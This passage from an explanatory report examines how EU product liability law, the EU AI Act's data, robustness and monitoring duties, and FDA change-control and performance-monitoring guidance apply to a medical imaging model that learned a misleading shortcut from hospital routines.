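To confirm a shortcut, an outside investigator would need the model, its training data, and deployment data with confirmed diagnoses. The investigator could then change the marker on an image to see whether the model's answer changed, and check whether the marker matched the diagnosis in the training data and still did in deployment. To judge the learning procedure, the investigator would also have to retrain on the same data in a different way. Public reports seldom contain enough technical detail for any of this, and Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know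 the exact cause. Even specialists can lack the evidence, as those who studied Google's flu model did.

### A claim for compensation

A court can order a company to hand over evidence that the public never sees. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles people to compensation for injuries and some other losses caused by defective products, including software. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products.

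An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it when the patient shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

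A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the company labelled the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A company that sold the marker-based model for general use should have expected some hospitals to assign machines at random. A label restricting the model to hospitals that follow the first hospital's routine would help the company, but might not be enough if use elsewhere was foreseeable.

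Proving causation would be fairly easy at either invented hospital. When the marker-based model gives a wrong answer, the lung sign would have given the right one 85% of the time, so reliance on the marker probably caused the error. Yet at the first hospital, the marker-based model makes a third as many errors as the sign-based model. A patient there could show that the shortcut probably caused a missed diagnosis and still lose the case if the court found the model as safe as people were entitled to expect.

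#### "The defect arose later"

A company can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, or arose afterwards. This defence should fail at the second hospital if staff there already assigned machines at random when the company released the model for general use, because the model was unsafe for that use from the start.

The case is harder if the first hospital changes its routine three years later. The rule "follow the marker" was in the model at release, so an engineer would say the fault was already there. But the directive defines a defect by the safety people can expect, not by its mechanism, so the company could argue that the model was safe enough at first and became defective only when the routine changed. No judgment under the new rules has settled this yet.

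An exception for software makes the question less important. A company can't use this defence if the defect is due to software, or to the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the cause is within the company's control. Control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A vendor that could have sent the hospital a retrained model would therefore lose the defence even if the court accepted that the defect arose later, though it could still argue that the model was never defective. A vendor that had no way to update the model it sold could still use the defence.

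Local retraining can shift responsibility to the hospital. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and puts it into service or makes it available on the market, counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own patients' data might meet this definition if the change created a new hazard or increased the risk. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect, but that is difficult when fine-tuning has adjusted weights throughout a network.

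#### "Nobody could have found it"

A company can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the company's staff knew about shortcuts. The defence should fail for the marker, because Zech's and DeGrave's teams had drawn attention to such cues by 2020.

The defence is more plausible for a shortcut based on scanner noise that nobody had recorded, since such a shortcut is hard to identify before release. But the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even without being able to explain it. A poor result at another hospital might be enough to reveal that the model was unsafe.

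A developer could defend the sepsis model's false alarms during the pandemic by pointing out that nobody knew about COVID-19 in 2018. However, the test also covers knowledge available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. If a court counted what doctors had learned by April 2020, a company that could still update the model would have a much weaker defence. This example only illustrates the rule, because the new directive does not cover products from 2018. EU countries can also keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product, so the result may depend on where the patient lives.

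The directive avoids dividing blame between the company and the hospital. If a defect and someone else's action together caused the damage, the company still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law.

The time limit is less favourable to victims of a latent fault. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release. This extends to 25 years if the patient could not sue in time because the injury was slow to appear, but not if only the defect was. If the hospital changed its routine in the eleventh year, patients then harmed by the unmodified model would have no claim under the directive.

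### Duties before and after release in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anyone is harmed. It requires providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to manage the quality of their training data and to monitor the systems in use, so regulators do not have to choose between faulty training and changed conditions as the cause of a failure.

The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or safety, act against them, and identify gaps in the data.

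Images from the first hospital could be representative for a model intended only for that hospital and still contain the shortcut. If the model were intended for hospitals generally, the developer would have to consider hospitals with other routines. Representative data would not solve the chest-tube problem. The duty to look for biases might cover it, although the article does not mention shortcuts by name.

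Article 15 of the EU AI Act concerns how a system performs, whatever the source of a fault. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, interprets this as resilience against disruptions to performance and discusses the difficulty of applying it.

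A fall from 95% to 50% accuracy is hard to reconcile with consistent performance. But the article does not define "appropriate", and under it the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not specify whose patients they must measure it on, so the developer of the marker-based model could truthfully report 95% from a held-out test.

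The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life after release. The provider must use these data to check that the system still meets the earlier requirements, including those on data and robustness, so monitoring does not replace the need for good data. The provider may get the information from hospitals, and in the marker case it would need their confirmed diagnoses. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

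These duties will have little practical effect for some time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment does not name Article 72 among the postponed provisions, but it postpones both the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check.

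A company that lawfully sells one copy of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A marker-based detector released in July 2028 could therefore be sold to new hospitals years later without meeting them. Retraining the detector to remove the shortcut might count as a significant change and trigger the full requirements, which could discourage the company from fixing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

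The EU's final text also allows the Commission to limit duties under Articles 10 and 15 where product law already gives equal protection, so the details for medical devices could still change. Once the duties apply, they could help injured patients, because a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered.

### Planned updates in the United States

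The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on making repairs easier. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI device reviewed in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the application to sell the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application.

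A plan could allow the developer to retrain the X-ray model on images from new hospitals, even if nobody had suspected the marker in advance. This would shorten the time between finding the failure and releasing a repair, but it would not ensure that the repair worked. If the plan called for testing updates only on images from the first hospital, a retrained model that still relied on the marker would pass, and one that had learned to rely on the lung sign instead would appear to have got worse.

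The FDA is less settled on how manufacturers should discover such failures. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It did so because changes in data can make a device less reliable and current evaluation methods are not designed to predict how it will behave as conditions change, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens in *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Another law firm, Fenwick, reports in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the request included questions on performance measures, monitoring systems and the role of human experts.

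The FDA's device centre included new frameworks for evaluating performance in use among its priorities for 2026, but they were still to come when Hogan Lovells described them in *AI as health care*. In its request, the FDA mentioned detecting changes in inputs and outputs. A framework that tracked only how often markers and positive answers occur would miss the failure at the second invented hospital, but one that also required a sample of confirmed diagnoses would detect it.
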